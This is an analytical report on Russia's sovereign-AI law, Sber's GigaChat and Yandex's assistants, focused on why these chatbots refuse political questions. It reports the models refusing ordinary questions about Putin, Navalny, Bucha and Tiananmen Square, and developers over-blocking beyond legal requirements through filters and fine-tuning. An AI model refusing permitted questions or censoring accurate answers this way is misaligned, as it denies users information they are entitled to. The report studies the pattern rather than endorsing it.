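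Chips are a more pressing problem. Gref said at a cybersecurity conference in September 2026 that developing Russian AI was very difficult under present conditions, and Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, agreed, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026). BFM.ru reported the same day that participants expected a lack of computing power to widen Russia's gap with China and the US. US export controls ban the sale of advanced accelerators to Russia, including the H100, which Sber itself gives as an example.

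Chinese chips are the obvious substitute. Sber has a commercial reason to want them, because it needs enough accelerators to train larger models and serve more customers. The political case is mixed, since Russia would depend less on American technology but more on Chinese suppliers. None of the conditions for sovereign status concerns where the chips were made, so the state asks for control over the model and the data centre but accepts foreign hardware. This is probably the only version of sovereignty that Sber could deliver soon.

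### Whether Yandex can claim the same status

Private ownership does not exclude Yandex, because the ownership condition for both sovereign and national status accepts control by either the state or Russian citizens. The unnamed sources who thought Sber's model fit for sovereign status placed Yandex's in the national category. If they are right, Yandex meets the ownership condition, and its status differs from Sber's because of how it builds its models. Yandex could seek sovereign status by developing a model entirely by itself, and Shadaev's forecast of at least two sovereign models is consistent with that.

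With national status, Yandex would have the same access as Sber to state support, state data and the copyright exemption. Their positions could differ once the government decides which uses to reserve, because it may admit both national and sovereign models or only sovereign ones. If it admits only sovereign models, a national YandexGPT would be excluded from the most sensitive government work, and GigaChat would have very few competitors there. The government has not yet decided, and its choice matters more to Sber's position as a national champion than anything in the law itself.

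## What GigaChat refuses to answer, and whether state ownership is the cause

GigaChat avoids many political questions, especially questions about Russian politics asked in Russian. Russia's speech laws and the caution they produce in developers explain this better than the state's stake in Sber does, because privately owned Yandex's models refuse in much the same way. But the evidence is thin, since the only large study covers models from 2024 and includes just two Russian developers.

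### The speech laws

Russian law restricts speech about the war in Ukraine, "extremism" and "foreign agents" (the state's label for people and organisations it considers under foreign influence). The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) names these as the rules most likely to make AI developers cautious.

The heaviest penalties concern the war. Article 207.3 of the Criminal Code, in force since March 2022, punishes knowingly false statements about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison in the most serious cases. "Discrediting" the army brings a fine for the first offense, and repeating it within a year can lead to prison. Calling for extremist activity online carries up to five years in prison. Media can be fined for mentioning a foreign agent without the required label.

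Russian criminal law punishes only individuals, so the prison terms apply to Sber's employees, not the bank. The fine for a company that discredits the army is ordinarily 300,000–500,000 roubles, less than Sber made in profit every ten seconds, on average, in 2025. A fine that small would hardly worry Sber, but prosecution of its staff or a block on the service might.

Legislators wrote these laws with human speakers in mind, and it is unclear who is liable for a chatbot's statements. According to T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*, the first draft of the 2026 AI law made developers, operators and owners liable for an unlawful answer if they knew or should have known that the system could produce it. It exempted those who had taken "exhaustive measures" to prevent such answers. It also required users not to bypass a model's built-in restrictions.

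The final law left these provisions out, which both helped and hurt Sber and Yandex. The speech laws still apply to them, without the exemption that could have protected a developer who had tried hard enough.

### The values check

From 1 March 2027, a model can qualify as sovereign or national only if the state has confirmed that it complies with Russian legislation and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The law leaves the procedure to the government, whose rules are still in draft.

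The law contains no list of banned questions and does not prescribe answers. The list of values in the first draft, as T-invariant quotes it, included mercy, humanism and human rights along with patriotism, service to the Fatherland and historical memory. A developer could not tell from this list whether a chatbot may explain how the opposition politician Alexei Navalny died in prison. The Atlantic Council expects developers to deal with this vagueness by doing more than the rules require, for example by refusing some requests and using official terms when they answer others.

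The values check has not begun, so it cannot have caused any refusal so far. Once it begins, only developers who want either status will have to pass it. Sber has good commercial reasons to apply for one, so the check could still make GigaChat more restrictive.

In April 2026 Alexander Shoitov, a deputy minister of digital development, called for AI systems to censor both questions and answers and to block certain requests, according to the Atlantic Council. On 2 December the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport told a congress of political consultants that the state must quickly build its preferred ideology into AI, according to Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026). He also said that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models. If he is right, a domestic model that refuses too much could drive users to systems the Kremlin does not control.

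### Where a developer can restrict a model

A developer can restrict what a model says at three points, and most use some combination of them:

- **Training data.** The developer removes texts on a forbidden subject before training. The model then lacks the facts, but it may invent something plausible to fill the gap.
- **Fine-tuning.** After the main training, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The facts remain in the model, so a persistent user can sometimes get at them.
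- **Output filter.** A separate program checks the answer, and often the question too, and replaces anything forbidden with a preset text.

A filter is more practical than retraining for enforcing Russia's bans, because the authorities keep naming new foreign agents and "undesirable" organisations. A developer can easily add a name to a filter, but retraining a large model for every new name would be far too expensive.

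T-invariant gives the example of *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a novel that sold hundreds of thousands of copies before the authorities began their campaign against books with supposed "LGBT influence". Yandex's assistant Alice (Alisa in Russian) tends to reply that it doesn't know enough about the book. It can begin to give a substantive answer to indirect questions, until the filter cuts it off.

Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the research project Policy Genome, recorded a filter removing one of Alice's answers, as he describes in *I tested Russia's AI*. He asked Alice in English whether the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha had been staged. Alice correctly named Russian forces as responsible, but seconds later a refusal replaced the answer.

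Sber has released several versions of GigaChat openly, including GigaChat 4, so it matters whether a restriction comes from a filter on Sber's servers or from training. A filter affects only people who use Sber's service, while a trained restriction remains in every downloaded copy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, a study of ten models, none of them Russian. They gave Chinese models political requests that differed only in the country concerned, and the models refused much more often when the country was China. This gap appeared even in models with open weights, so downloading a model does not necessarily free a user from its developer's restrictions.

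Some indirect evidence suggests that Russian tuning need not have this effect. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four related models without filters on ten disputed claims about the war in Ukraine. Saiga, a version of Google's Gemma 3 adapted for Russian, rejected the Kremlin's claims most strongly, and a version adapted for Ukrainian resisted them least when questioned in Russian. But Saiga started from an American model, whereas Sber says it trains its own from scratch, so the result tells us little about GigaChat's weights.

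Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of what GigaChat 3, 3.5 or 4 refuses to answer, or a comparison of the open weights with the chatbot. Researchers with enough computing power could compare them fairly easily by putting the same questions to a downloaded copy and to Sber's service. If only the service refused, the restriction would be in the software around the model.

### What the tests of GigaChat found

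*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a study from Ghent University, provides the best evidence. It analysed how 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia responded when asked to "tell me about" a political figure. The 2,371 figures included politicians, diplomats, activists and soldiers, all with Wikipedia articles in the six official languages of the United Nations. The study asked each model in whichever of those languages it supported.

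This produced 156,486 responses. A separate language model compared each one with Wikipedia and classed 3.3% (about 5,200) as refusals and another 8.8% as hallucinations, meaning they described somebody else.

The researchers call refusals hard censorship and divide them into error messages, preset replies and refusals generated by the model. They assume that the first two come from a filter and the third from fine-tuning. They call it soft censorship when an answer omits something important. They count a fact, such as a person having committed a particular crime, as important if at least 80% of the models' responses mentioned it.

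GigaChat and YandexGPT stood out for hard censorship:

| | GigaChat | YandexGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Max Preview 1.0.26.20 | 4 Lite |
| Languages with many refusals | Russian | Russian and Spanish |
| Figures with most refusals | Born in Russia | Born in Russia |
| Preset replies | Yes | Yes |
| Refusals in the model's own words | Some | Many |
| Soft censorship | Not among the highest | Among the highest |

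Both models refused most often in Russian, the language of their main audience, and about Russian politicians. Their preset replies suggest that both companies used filters. YandexGPT also generated many refusals that were not preset, which suggests that Yandex relied more on fine-tuning than Sber did.

The difference in soft censorship may mean less than it seems. GigaChat's answers were about twice as long as YandexGPT's on average, and a shorter answer leaves more out, whatever the reason for its length. The benchmark for what a model should mention also came from a mostly Western group of models.

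A lack of information is a poor explanation for the Russian pattern, although it may account for some of the refusals, because a reply that the model had no information about a person could count as refusing. A Russian company's model ought to have more information about Russian politicians than about Brazilian ones, so a lack of information should produce fewer refusals about the Russian politicians. It also doesn't explain why different questions received the same preset text.

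The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Noels and colleagues tested versions from 2024, and Sber has since released several new generations of GigaChat. Filters can also change within hours, so even a perfect measurement from 2024 would be an unreliable guide to GigaChat today.

Meduza's *‘Certain topics are temporarily restricted’*, an informal test from January 2025, is the best source on what users saw. Journalists asked GigaChat what had happened on 24 February 2022 (the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine), which side should concede, how Navalny had died and what kind of political regime Russia had. Each time, GigaChat gave the same reply, that it has no opinions of its own and that certain topics were "temporarily restricted". When they asked about Navalny again, GigaChat told them to try in an hour.

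GigaChat also refused to discuss the events of 1989 in Tiananmen Square. But when the journalists asked about the "Tank Man" photograph without naming the square, it described the protests, the army's violence and China's censorship of the subject. It then refused to say how many people had died. The model evidently had information about the events, and the restriction seems to have depended on the wording of the question.

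Sber's image generator, Kandinsky, had a similarly crude filter. For *Generic visuality of war?* (2025), Makhortykh and Bareikytė asked it in March 2024 for pictures of 41 Ukrainian cities and towns under attack, occupied or liberated. Kandinsky refused every prompt that contained the word "Ukraine", even for a picture of a city under attack by Ukraine, which would have suited Russian propaganda. It also refused 49% of the remaining prompts, which named Russia or NATO, while the American generator Midjourney refused none.

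The most recent evidence on GigaChat is from 5 December 2026. Anna Ryzhova, who studies language models and Russian propaganda at the University of Passau, told a Meduza podcast that both GigaChat and Yandex's Alice AI refuse to answer even innocent questions about Putin. The podcast's published summary gives no refusal rates or model versions, so it is evidence that the refusals have continued but not of how common they are.

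### Yandex as a comparison

If state ownership caused GigaChat's refusals, models from a private Russian developer such as Yandex should refuse less. Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors in 2024 (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *Russia's war in Ukraine*), and the state has no controlling stake. Yet in the Ghent study, Yandex's model refused in the same language and about the same group of people as Sber's. Sber and Yandex have different owners but work under the same speech laws, so the laws are the more likely cause.

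One objection is that Yandex is privately owned but not independent of the state. Nilsson-Julien writes that state censorship heavily influences the company and its search engines, and the Lithuanian outlet Respublica argues that the forced restructuring ended its independence. Private owners in Russia also have reason to fear the state. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, reports that Oleg Tinkov, the founder of a large digital bank, said pressure from Putin's administration forced him to sell his 35% stake after he criticised the invasion.

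This objection weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show that ownership is the cause. If the state can make Yandex this cautious without a controlling stake, it presumably doesn't need one in Sber either, so GigaChat would probably keep refusing the same questions if the state sold its shares.

The small sample is a bigger problem. Comparing two developers can show that models refuse in this way without state ownership, but not that ownership has no effect. Sber and Yandex also differ in their training data, model sizes and filters. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that differences between Chinese and American models can't show what regulation causes, because the models' origins differ in so many other ways.

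Their solution, varying one detail of a request within the same model, would work here too. Researchers could ask GigaChat and YandexGPT to criticize Sber, the Finance Ministry and a comparable private bank. If GigaChat avoided criticizing its owner and YandexGPT did not, state ownership would be a plausible reason.

General caution about politically awkward topics is a simpler explanation than state ownership for GigaChat's refusal to answer questions about China. Ownership could explain it, since Russia's laws on the army, extremism and foreign agents don't obviously cover Tiananmen Square, and a state-controlled bank might well avoid offending Russia's most important partner. But Noels and colleagues write that the Russian models in general, including Yandex's, tended to refuse more often when asked about Chinese political figures.

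### The officials who wanted answers

Some senior officials have attacked Russian assistants for refusing to answer questions. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, head of the presidential Human Rights Council, complained that Alice and Marusia, an assistant from the social network VK, would not say whom the Donbas region belonged to or what had happened in Bucha. He said he had expected harsh propaganda from ChatGPT but found that it gave both sides, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions*. Earlier that month former president Dmitry Medvedev had called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging questions about the seizure of Russian assets and the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera.

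Yandex's AI chief, Krainov, replied to Fadeyev that avoiding an answer was the best the company could do for now. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* reports him as saying that a mistake on some subjects could lead to criminal prosecution, and that a wrong answer would probably have got the assistant banned. This is the most direct statement of motive from any Russian developer in these disputes. Krainov had an interest in blaming the law, but he was speaking to officials who wanted Yandex to stop avoiding answers, and he could have pleased them by promising that it would.

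Liu and colleagues describe how a company that can be punished for saying too much, but not for saying too little, will block more than the state requires. The complaints suggest that at least some refusals went beyond what the state required. Officials did not mention GigaChat, so applying Krainov's explanation to Sber is an inference, though Sber's staff face the same criminal code.

These critics were not asking for free discussion, so a model can satisfy them by repeating the official line. Igor Ashmanov, another member of the council, objected to giving children several versions of what happened in Bucha and said that a child should have one answer.

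Alice may have moved in that direction. In January 2026 Samokhodskyi asked it seven questions about the war, in three languages. Alice refused six of the seven (86%) in English, but in Russian it gave the Kremlin's version in 86% of its answers and, according to Respublica, refused none. Seven questions are very few, and Samokhodskyi says in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* that the method is not meant to prove intent or causes. Still, the results differ greatly from 2024, when YandexGPT often refused to answer in Russian. Samokhodskyi didn't test GigaChat, so we don't know whether Sber has made a similar change.

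Direct instructions from the state would be the clearest evidence that it controls GigaChat's answers. Shoitov and Rapoport were speaking about AI in general and gave Sber no order, and none of the tests described here documents one. The state could give an order privately, since Gref can speak to Putin directly and the finance minister chairs Sber's supervisory board. But it has less need to do so when the speech laws already make refusing to answer the safest choice.
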